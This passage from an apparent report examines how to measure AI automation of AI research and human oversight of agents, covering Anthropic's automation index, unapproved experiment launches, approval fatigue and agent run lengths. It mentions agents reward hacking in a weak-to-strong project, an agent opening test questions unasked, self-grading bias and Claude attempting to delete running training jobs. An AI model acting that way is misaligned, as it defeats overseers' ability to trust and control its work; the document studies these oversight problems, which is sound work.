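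The forecast of 90% was far off for the industry as a whole. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at about 20% to 40% in most businesses. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure of 47% from a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Developers may misremember how much of their code came from AI, but even a large error would leave these averages well below 90%.

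GitHub's figures measure the number of changes, not the amount of code. Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents opened more than 40% of the platform's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A person may have written part of an agent's pull request, and a project may reject it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributes 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub to Claude Code, which is probably too low if the figure relies on labels.

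Amodei's more cautious suggestion was that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026. Measured by merged lines, this also did not happen at Anthropic as a whole, unless nearly all the lines not credited to AI were misattributed or auto-generated. It came close to happening for one product, Claude Cowork. According to Fortune, Anthropic says Claude wrote almost all of it.

### Who types and who decides

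Claude almost certainly types most of the code that Anthropic merges. Anthropic has stated what it counted, and most of the flaws it admits in its measurement would make Claude's reported share too low. Google's claim of 75% is plausible but weaker, because outsiders don't know what it is a percentage of. Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they benefit from reporting a high number.

Google's statements also mention human checking. Pichai said in 2024 that engineers "reviewed and accepted" AI-generated code, and in 2026 that they "approved" it. *The Pulse #113*, from the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, found the 2024 wording more interesting than the 25% figure and took it to mean that no such code reached users without human review. The 2026 wording is weaker, because an engineer can approve a change after reading every line or after glancing at a summary. Pichai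 may not have intended a difference. Either way, the 75% figure would be the same at a company with careful reviewers and at one like Laboratory B.

With Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, an engineer who spent one hour a day reading code before merging it in 2024 would now need eight hours to read it all at the same pace. She has more time to review because Claude writes the code, but hardly that much more. The share of code Claude writes doesn't show whether she reads faster, reads only the risky parts or leaves the rest to automated checks.

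The published shares are even less informative about research decisions. When Amodei made his forecast, he expected programmers to still specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure, even with AI writing 90% of the code. The share also can't exceed 100%, so once AI writes nearly all of a company's code, the company could let agents choose the experiments as well and its published share would barely change.

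## Grading how much of a research task AI leads

A grade for a whole task can account for who made the decisions as well as who wrote the code, unlike a measure of AI's share of the code. Anthropic now grades its own research this way, using a scale that Epoch AI published in June 2026 alongside its list of research tasks.

### The levels from AL0 to AL5

Epoch AI numbers its levels from 0 to 5, and Anthropic writes them as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The table applies each definition to one task from the duplicates case. The researcher must decide how similar two documents must be before the filter removes one, and she can test a threshold by training a small model on the data filtered at that threshold.

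| Level | Epoch AI's definition | The threshold task |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | The researcher picks the thresholds, writes the code, trains the models and compares them herself |
| AL1 | Marginal: AI occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | She asks a chatbot which thresholds other researchers have used, then works as before |
| AL2 | Assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while the human mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts the comparison script. She reads every line and plans each step |
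| AL3 | Collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, while the human makes the calls and stitches things together | She names a threshold and an agent trains and tests a model with it. She reads the result and names the next one |
| AL4 | Leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while the human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output | She asks for the best threshold. The agent picks the values, trains the models and recommends one. She tells it once to use a larger sample, then approves |
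| AL5 | Autonomous: AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent picks a threshold and puts it into the data code, and nobody looks at the choice |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters a great deal for oversight because the agent begins to make the decisions in the middle of the task. At AL3 the researcher sees each result before the work continues, while at AL4 she sees the intermediate decisions only if she looks for them. The agent's choice of folder in the duplicates experiment was one such decision, and a researcher who directed the work closely would probably have made it herself.

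Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will find better ways to make them. Unlike Anthropic, it used the scale to estimate how far current AI systems in general automate each task. A company can instead grade how its own staff and agents actually did the work.

### Six phases of research

The list behind the scale is modelled on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. O\*NET describes the tasks and skills of roughly 1,000 occupations, according to the website Envisioning's summary of Epoch AI's proposal. It is too coarse for tracking AI research. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost the whole job.

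Epoch AI instead divides the work into six phases, each with its own inputs and outputs. In the duplicates case, these are *decide* (choosing duplicates over other ideas), *design* (turning the idea into a comparison of two models), *build* (making the filter), *run* (training the models), *analyse* (explaining the difference in their scores) and *communicate* (telling colleagues about the findings). The phases also include work beyond single experiments. For example, *run* includes keeping large computing clusters and the company's public services working.

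Epoch AI considered dividing the work by stages of a model's training, but tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared in several stages. Within a phase, it split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to use a promising training recipe at a larger scale.

An average over all six phases can hide the most important difference between two companies. Suppose each phase holds a sixth of the work, and agents lead everything in build and run at one company and everything in decide and design at another. Both would report AL4 for a third of their work, even though people still determine what the first company investigates and no longer do at the second.

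### How Anthropic built its index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its July 2026 internal work records, including documents and Slack chat messages. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

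Work records are a reasonable source of evidence about tasks that leave no code, such as choosing between two experiments, but they contain only what people wrote down. If the researcher in the duplicates case posts "filter works, scores are up", a grader who reads only that message can't tell whether she or an agent chose the threshold. A decision she made aloud over lunch may not appear at all. Agents' session logs would fill some of these gaps, at least for the work the agents did.

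The percentage also depends on how much weight each category gets. Suppose a company has only two categories of work. Agents lead in fixing failing tests, which came up 200 times and took half an hour each time. People lead in choosing training data, which came up five times and took 60 hours each time.

| What gets equal weight | Share of work at AL4 |
|---|---|
| Each category | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Each task | 200 of 205 (98%) |
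| Each hour | 100 of 400 (25%) |

News reports describe Anthropic's result as a percentage of its "work", which could mean any of these. A reader needs the weights to know whether 26% at AL4 represents many small jobs or a quarter of the company's research effort.

### A quarter of the work at AL4

*AI is now building AI*, by Raj, reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas reached AL5. By subtraction, AL3 alone accounted for more than 64% of the work, and AL0 to AL2 together for less than 10%.

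The absence of AL5 partly reflects a strict definition. Epoch AI's top level allows "little or no human involvement". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's AL5 as an AI system that identifies a problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without a human. An agent that repaired a known fault unsupervised might meet Epoch AI's definition, but it would not meet Anthropic's because a person had already identified the fault. So the result rules out areas where Claude handles everything from noticing a problem to deploying the solution, but not individual jobs that no human checked.

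The share at AL4 can also rise without anyone handing over a task. Suppose people did 100 tasks in February, none of them at AL4, and did the same 100 in the same way in August. If agents also took on 35 small jobs that nobody would otherwise have started, AL4 would make up 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. Anthropic has added work of this type, such as the 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April, although it's unlikely to explain the entire increase. Epoch AI also foresaw the opposite problem, that agents may not need some human tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise an experiment for colleagues. When such tasks disappear, the share changes even if nobody works differently on the rest.

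Raj reports that Anthropic plans to keep publishing these measurements. On 17 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still cited the September figures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a November statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a company report within weeks on the speed of AI progress there. That report might not include a new value for the index, because speed is a separate question.

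### Hard cases between AL3 and AL4

Most of Anthropic's work is at AL3 and a quarter is at AL4, so the headline figure depends on where the boundary between these two levels is drawn. Epoch AI defines the levels by how much the AI does, how detailed the request is and what the human does while the AI works. Tasks are hard to rate when these criteria point to different levels, as they often do.

| What happened | Reason for AL3 | Reason for AL4 |
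|---|---|---|
| The researcher writes a detailed two-page plan, and the agent follows it overnight without human contact | Her plan directed every step | The agent did the work end to end |
| She makes a one-line request, then redirects the agent twelve times | She kept making the calls | The request was high-level, and the agent did nearly all the work |
| Three agents each complete one part, and she combines the parts | She stitched the task together | Each agent led its own part |
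| The agent does everything except judge whether the improvement is real | She made the decision that mattered most | The agent completed most of the task |

A rater who looks mainly at the wording of the request would grade the overnight run AL3 and the run with twelve redirections AL4. A rater who looks mainly at human contact would reverse the grades. For oversight, the first rater has the runs in the wrong order, because nobody was present to notice a mistake in the overnight run.

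The three agents show that the grade also depends on the size of a task. The company has three tasks at AL4 if each part counts as a task, but one at AL3 if the whole job does. The same records could therefore produce a higher index with narrow categories than with broad ones.

Even under a precise rule, the share of tasks graded AL4 can vary widely depending on how many interventions it allows. Suppose agents mostly completed 60 of 100 tasks after a short request. The researcher never intervened in 12 of those, intervened once in 14, twice in another 14, and more often in the remaining 20. The same 100 tasks would give an AL4 share of 12% if the level allowed no interventions, 26% if it allowed one, and 40% if it allowed two. Epoch AI's definition says that the human "course-corrects" but sets no limit on how often.

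The increase since February is harder to explain by a loose grading rule. If AI's independence varies across tasks along a bell curve that the levels divide into slices, Anthropic's August figures put 26% of tasks above the lower edge of AL4 and about 90% above the lower edge of AL3. Moving the AL4 edge down by a fifth of the width of the AL3 slice would change the 26% to about 40%, and moving it up by the same amount would change it to about 15%. But for the share to rise from 1% to 26%, the average task would have to move up by almost nine tenths of that width, assuming the spread of the curve stays the same. Small inconsistencies between raters could easily put the index off by ten percentage points, but they probably couldn't produce the whole rise, as long as Anthropic graded both months by the same rule.

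The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may reflect a smaller change in AI's role than it appears to. On this simple model, a typical task moved up by less than one level, and the share grew sharply because many tasks were already close to the boundary and crossed it together.

### Claude grades Claude's work

The most obvious objection to the index is that Claude rates its own contribution. It might credit itself with a decision that a person made, or accept an agent's confident summary of work that a person had to fix. It might also credit the person who posted a result for work that Claude did.

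Using a separate Claude model as the grader helps somewhat, because it has no earlier conclusion of its own that could bias the grade. But it may miss the same things as the Claude model that investigated the tasks, since the two probably had similar training. If Anthropic switches to a newer grader, a later figure could rise because the new model applies the definitions more loosely, which would make comparisons over time unreliable.

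Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company named the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work as a challenge, along with the lack of standard methods. As its main remedy, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would monitor measures such as the index and have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This was still a plan when the September figures came out, so readers had to rely on the company's own process.

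Asking staff instead wouldn't necessarily be better. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI research section of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. It found that the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The index clearly improves on the survey's sample size and detail, with 15,000 tasks in 378 specific categories. Calibration is still the weak point, and a model's judgement needs testing for it as much as a person's does.

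Anthropic could test the grader by having people who took no part in the tasks grade a few hundred of them from the full session logs, without seeing Claude's grades. Most of these tasks should be near the boundary between AL3 and AL4, where the figure is most sensitive to grading errors, because agreement on easy cases would make the grader look more reliable there than it is. A model from another company could grade the same tasks to check whether Claude favours itself.

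METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company, rather than how much of the research AI leads. According to ETV Bharat, its main finding was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. By McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which fits with the absence of AL5. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't use it to check the grades.

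### Nine agents and a score chosen by people

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much a grade depends on where the task begins. The project was about *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker AI model teaches a stronger one. The aim is for the stronger model to learn the task without learning the weaker model's mistakes. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

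The project measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and the best possible score is 80, a student that scores 70 has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of Anthropic's researchers first spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier research, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, or about 89 hours each, at a cost of roughly $18,000. The agents put in much more time than the researchers, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put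 in 112 hours. The two models used in the experiments were also small, so the result doesn't show that the methods would work on the company's largest ones.

If the task was to raise the PGR, the agents' work was at least AL4, and perhaps AL5 under Epoch AI's wording. AL3 is defensible if the task was to find out how weak models can supervise stronger ones, because people made two of the most important decisions. Choosing the score was a separate task, which people led. An index that counted each experiment separately would record many tasks at AL4 or above and only one below AL4.

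Much of the result depended on that single task. Anthropic's technical report describes how the agents hacked rewards in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. It concludes that automated research is already practical for problems with a gradable outcome, and that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. In a follow-up released by Anthropic in August, Claude trained models to do better on several public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy, so the agents again worked towards scores that already existed.

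When agents lead the experiments, human influence can be limited to a few choices made before the first run. This division of labour may be sensible if people use the time they save to work on the scoring and look for ways to cheat it. If they don't, nine agents can spend 800 hours optimising the wrong metric, and the work would still be graded AL4.

### What "a human supervises" covers

An AL4 grade doesn't show how often the human checks on the agent. In the threshold task, one researcher might check the agent every half hour, and another might return after two days to approve its recommendation. Both cases would be graded AL4, but in the second an error could go unnoticed for two days. Other measures partly cover this, such as the share of longer tasks with human interventions, which OpenAI published in September.

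The grade also doesn't show how closely the person reviews the work. Someone who approves everything unread is arguably working at AL5, but her approvals make the record look like AL4. A grader working from Slack messages would have trouble telling the difference. The monitoring figures that Anthropic published alongside the index don't show how carefully people review the work either, since they mostly describe automated checks.

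The effect of supervision is the hardest to measure, because nobody sees what the agent would have done without it. A company could find out for a sample of tasks by copying the agent and its work just before each time a researcher intervenes. The copy would continue alone in an isolated environment, and the company would compare the two results. If they are equally good, the intervention made little difference. If the copy trains on the test questions and the supervised agent doesn't, the researcher prevented an error.

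This comparison covers only cases where someone stepped in. To learn about the rest, the company would need a second person to read the full logs of some AL4 tasks in which the supervisor changed nothing. Some of those tasks will have needed no correction. In others, like the duplicates experiment, the supervisor will have missed the problem, but both kinds get the same grade in the index.

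## Experiments launched without human approval

A grade for a whole task doesn't show whether anyone allowed the experiments in it to start. To measure that, a company can divide the launches that no human approved by all launches:

unapproved-launch share = launches without human approval ÷ all launches

If staff and agents start 1,000 jobs in a week, and people approved 700 of them beforehand, the share launched without human approval is 30%. Checking whether a company obeys a rule that forbids agents to start certain experiments without human approval requires a count like this. Each term in the calculation can be defined in several ways, and the choice of definitions can move the result from 0% to 100%.

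The denominator includes jobs that people start themselves, which count as approved because a person decided to run them. Suppose staff start 600 of 1,000 jobs and agents start the other 400, of which people approve 100. The unapproved share is then 30% of all launches but 75% of agents' launches. The 75% is more useful for judging oversight of agents, because the 30% would rise if staff started fewer jobs themselves, even if they handled agents' requests exactly as before.

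### What counts as one launch

The duplicates experiment needs two training jobs, one for each model. Researchers usually think in experiments, but to count them, someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Jobs are easier to count because the software that assigns them to machines logs each one. But an agent can submit a single job that trains 50 models one after another, and the log will show one launch.

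Automatic restarts after crashes can also inflate the unapproved share. If a person approves ten jobs and each crashes and restarts nine times, counting every restart as a new launch gives an unapproved share of 90%, although the agent made no new decisions. Leaving out failed jobs would be worse, because a job that occupies half the cluster for two days before crashing has already used the resources that approval was supposed to control. A sensible rule would group a restart with the original job if the code, data and settings are the same, and count it as a new launch if any of them changed. Under this rule, the duplicates job with the extra text counts as an unapproved launch.

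Counting jobs also gives a five-minute test the same weight as a month of training. The alternative is to count computing time, for instance in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Suppose agents start 990 small tests without approval, each using one GPU-hour, while people approve ten large jobs of 1,000 GPU-hours each. The unapproved share is 99% by jobs and 9% by computing time. If one of the ten large jobs also starts without approval, the unapproved share rises only from 99.0% to 99.1% by jobs but doubles to 18% by computing time.

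A company could easily publish both the number of jobs its agents launch without human approval and the computing time those jobs use. The number of jobs shows how often agents decide on their own to start something, and the computing time shows how much of the cluster they use when they do. Neither measures how dangerous a job is, because a small job can do serious damage if it has access to the wrong data or systems.

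### One plan and 200 jobs

Suppose the researcher asks an agent to find the best similarity threshold for her filter. The agent proposes testing each of 20 thresholds on five text samples with two model sizes, which makes 200 jobs. She reads and approves the plan, and the agent starts the jobs overnight. The unapproved share is 0% if we count plans, because she approved the only one, but 100% if we count jobs, because she made no decision about any particular job.

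The company could have handled the same 200 jobs in other ways:

| Arrangement | What a person decides before the jobs start | Human decisions | Unapproved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each launch | Whether each job may start | 200 | 0% |
| Approval of a plan | Whether the whole set may start | 1 | 0% by plan, 100% by job |
| Standing permission within a budget | Nothing now, but someone earlier allowed all jobs below a limit | 0 | 0% or 100%, depending on whether the earlier decision counts |
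| Approval by another AI system | Nothing | 0 | 100% |
| Notice after the fact | Nothing, but a message arrives once a job is running | 0 | 100% |

It seems fairest to count a job as approved if it stays within the plan's stated limits, such as which data and models the agent may use and how many jobs it may start. If the agent starts 240 jobs and 40 of them use text that the plan didn't mention, then 40 of 240 launches (17%) are unapproved. If each of those 40 jobs trains a model that takes ten times as much computing time as each of the other jobs, the unapproved jobs use 67% of the total computing time. This method only works if the plan is specific, because a plan that reads "test thresholds for the filter" would cover almost anything the agent did.

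Standing permission to run jobs below a set size doesn't limit an agent's total compute use. With a limit of 100 GPU-hours per job, an agent could start 200 jobs of 90 GPU-hours each and use 18,000 GPU-hours without asking anyone, so the company also needs a limit on the total. The permission can also outlast the reasons for it. A manager who trusted last year's agent with small jobs may never have considered whether this year's agent should have the same freedom.

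Approval by another AI system is already common for individual actions. In August 2026, Anthropic started making such a check the default on several of its subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An AI classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight to improve evaluation scores and hand over finished changes in the morning. Approval here means a human decision, so anything the classifier lets through counts as unapproved. A company that counted the classifier's decisions as approvals could report that 0% of its experiments were launched without approval, even if no person ever looked at a launch.

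Notifying a human after an experiment starts can preserve some control, though it isn't approval. If a training job takes three days and somebody reads the message within an hour, that person can stop the job before it uses most of its computing time. The notice comes too late if the job deletes data in its first minute, or if it is one of 200 messages that arrive overnight.

### Permission lists and what they leave out

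A company has to decide which launches need approval before it can tell which ones went ahead without it. The permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose would record those decisions, including where a company requires no approval and where it made important exceptions. They consider the lists fairly feasible, because any company that uses agents for research must already decide what the agents may access.

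The duplicates researcher's company might let agents start jobs of up to 100 GPU-hours on their own, require an approved plan for larger ones, and forbid agents to open test questions without permission. In her case the rule on test questions would have mattered most, because the agent would have had to ask before it used the folder. No rule about launches would have stopped the experiment, since the training jobs were small and she had approved them.

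With such a list, the company can tell which unapproved launches were forbidden. At a company that lets agents run small tests freely, 90% of experiments could launch without approval and none of them break a rule. A stricter company where only 5% launch without approval would probably have the more urgent problem if all of those launches broke the rules.

Chan and colleagues treat the list as a sign of how much oversight a company needs. They don't treat it as a measure of actual oversight, since practice can be looser than the written rules. They also note that very reliable agents might need less oversight even when the list allows them to do a lot. They suggest studying practice with a separate survey, which a company could attach to the sign-off for a large training run. It would ask, for example, whether people adopted an AI system's recommendation without much change and how they oversaw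 the system. Researchers might play down the AI's role to protect their reputations, so it would help to compare the answers with logs.

A rule can also permit far more than its wording suggests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. These are customers' settings on their own machines, and an AI company can enforce stricter rules on its cluster that individual researchers can't change. But a company could easily list permission to run Python scripts as a minor item.

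A single approval can be just as broad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, gives the example of a routine-looking request to run setup.py. Whoever approves it also approves any code inside the file. Approval prompts that gave users too little information were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports in the study. The equivalent for an experiment launch is a request that names a script but not the data it will load.

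### When approval becomes a formality

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

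Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

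The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own code. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these prompts with its automated check. Even so, the testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and people working on their own code could refuse three times as often and still approve most of them.

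If the drop during long sessions also occurs when people approve experiments, approving each launch could be a poor way to supervise the 200 threshold jobs. The researcher would see three quarters of the requests after she had answered 50. The share of unapproved launches would be 0%, even though she would probably stop paying attention long before the end. Reviewing the plan carefully once might be more useful. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but 3% of individual requests, so they seem to think about the plans. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch.

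*Automation complacency* is the tendency to check a machine too little because it usually works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks and pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Both conditions are likely to apply to AI researchers. OpenAI reports that more and more of its researchers run four or more agents at once. Each agent may make its own approval requests.

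Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The proportion for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully review an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review can't make up for careless approvals, because some of an agent's actions leave no trace in the code.

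Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so review may be weakest where agents do the most. The developers described their own habits and weren't a representative sample, so the differences between groups are more informative than the exact percentages.

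Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve, without careful review, four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that such comparisons give people something concrete to check. An approval request for an experiment could also show what differs from the last approved job. In the duplicates case, a line showing that the agent had added a folder called "test questions" might have been enough to alert the reviewer.

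Companies should be cautious about granting agents standing permissions based on past approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the requests they receive from agents. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a company automatically granted standing permission for any request that someone had approved 50 times, it could permanently allow something that person approved out of fatigue.

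People who rarely approve individual actions may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, according to an Anthropic study that Wu and colleagues cite.

### A low share with weak oversight

An experiment with simulated agents shows that people can approve everything and still let through a lot that they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

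One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the third group first set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing for each whether the agent could always act, had to ask or could never act.

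| Group | Actions sent to the participant, of 18 | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| AI model decided some | 10 | 54% |
| Set standing rules | 10.9 on average | 40% |

In the group whose approval was required for every action, the equivalent of the unapproved-launch share was 0%, but participants still let through 40% of the excessive actions. The other two groups received almost the same number of requests, yet the group with standing rules blocked noticeably less. The number of requests a person receives is therefore a poor measure of how much that person blocks.

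Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, so the standing rules were not usually the cause. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 67% of the requests for excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that had to review every action. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test this explanation, and participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

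The result needs some caution because Yan assigned the last participants all to the standing-rules group instead of at random. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between that group and the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable. Some of the "excessive" actions may also have been welcome. In the standing-rules group, 31 people received a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight, and all of them said yes. An AI researcher who approves an extra experiment may likewise be glad that the agent thought of it, and her approval isn't a failure of oversight if she understood what she was approving.

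The planted flaws that Pistillo and colleagues propose could also test approvals. A company could occasionally slip a flawed launch request in among the real ones, with software ready to stop the job if someone approved it. The proportion of flawed requests that people refuse would be useful to report beside the share of launches that no one approved. A laboratory where 60% of launches are unapproved but staff refuse nine out of ten planted requests may well have better oversight than one where every launch is approved but staff refuse one in ten, provided the first laboratory sends the risky launches to people.

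### What developers publish instead

No AI developer appears to publish the share of its experiments that are launched without human approval. The fourteen metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues don't include this share either, although their permission lists and their survey on high-stakes decisions come close to measuring it.

Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* covers figures from Anthropic dated September 2026. It reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automated system or a person screens "every action". The screening involved more than one billion decisions that month, and people could not have made most of them. It blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. If starting an experiment counts as an action, every launch passed a check, but the figures don't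 show how many launches a person approved.

Anthropic also uses the automatic mode as the default for its own work with Claude Code, so agents there probably start many jobs without a separate human decision, perhaps under plans that people have approved. In one internal case, the check stopped Claude from deleting training jobs that were running on hundreds of GPUs. The share of jobs launched without approval would not include that attempt, because it counts only jobs that agents start. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists the oversight measures that Anthropic proposes for the industry, which are how much agent activity a company monitors, how long review takes and how often monitoring flags something. These measures don't include human approval of launches.

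OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company doesn't define an experiment in the report, and it notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. It says that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, which suggests that the largest steps need human approval but doesn't settle whether ordinary experiments do.

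The record measures volume, and the same volume is consistent with very different levels of approval. Suppose a team doubles its experiments from 1,000 to 2,000 a month. If staff still have time to approve only 1,000, the unapproved share rises from 0% to 50%. If they instead approve plans that each cover twice as many experiments, the unapproved share of plans stays at 0%, but each experiment gets about half as much human attention. If they approve all 2,000 experiments one at a time, the unapproved share also stays at 0%, but they may be approving most of them without reading the requests.

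## How long agents run without human contact

After an experiment starts, the agent may work for a minute or for two days before a person looks at it again, and approval figures don't show how long. A company can measure this time as *run length*, the time from an instruction until the agent stops, or as the *contact gap*, the time the agent works between human contacts. It can also count interventions per task.

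Suppose the duplicates researcher starts an agent on her threshold tests at 6 pm. At 7 pm she reads the log and changes nothing. At 8 pm she tells the agent to use a larger sample, then stops for the night. The agent finishes at 4 am, and she reads the results at 9 am. The run lasted ten hours, with one intervention and contact gaps of one, one and eight hours. If the agent made a mistake just after 8 pm, nobody could have noticed it for 13 hours, eight while the agent was running and five after it finished. When an error does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, those 13 hours matter more than the length of the run.

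Waiting time can distort these measures. If the agent had stopped at 9 pm to ask a question and she had answered at 9 am, counting the wait would add 12 hours in which the agent did nothing. Contacts are also hard to record. Software records her message at 8 pm but may miss that she read the agent's log at 7 pm, which makes the gap between contacts look longer than it was. If she approves a request without reading it, the gap looks shorter than it was, because the software records a contact even though she learned nothing about the run.

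### Short typical runs and a few long ones

Suppose agents complete 90 runs of 10 minutes and 10 runs of 600 minutes. The median is 10 minutes and the mean is 69 minutes, though no run lasted close to 69 minutes. The ten long runs account for 6,000 of the 6,900 minutes, or 87% of all agent time, so someone who checked on the agents at a random moment would usually find them in a 600-minute run. If a company published only the median, its agents would appear to stop every ten minutes.

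The mean can also fall without any change in the long runs. If staff start another 100 ten-minute runs the next month, the mean drops to about 40 minutes, but agents still spend 100 hours in ten-hour runs. Publishing the total hours that agents spent in runs above some length, such as one hour, would be more useful for oversight.

The same pattern appears in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use Claude Code and other agents built on Claude. It measures the length of *turns*. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

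The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that growing trust among users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. So a percentile can change because different people are using the tool, even if each of them supervises it as before.

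Anthropic's own staff also intervened less, from an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which makes it more likely that staff stepped in less because Claude needed less help. The evidence is limited, though, because Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether it had succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

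### Actions per instruction

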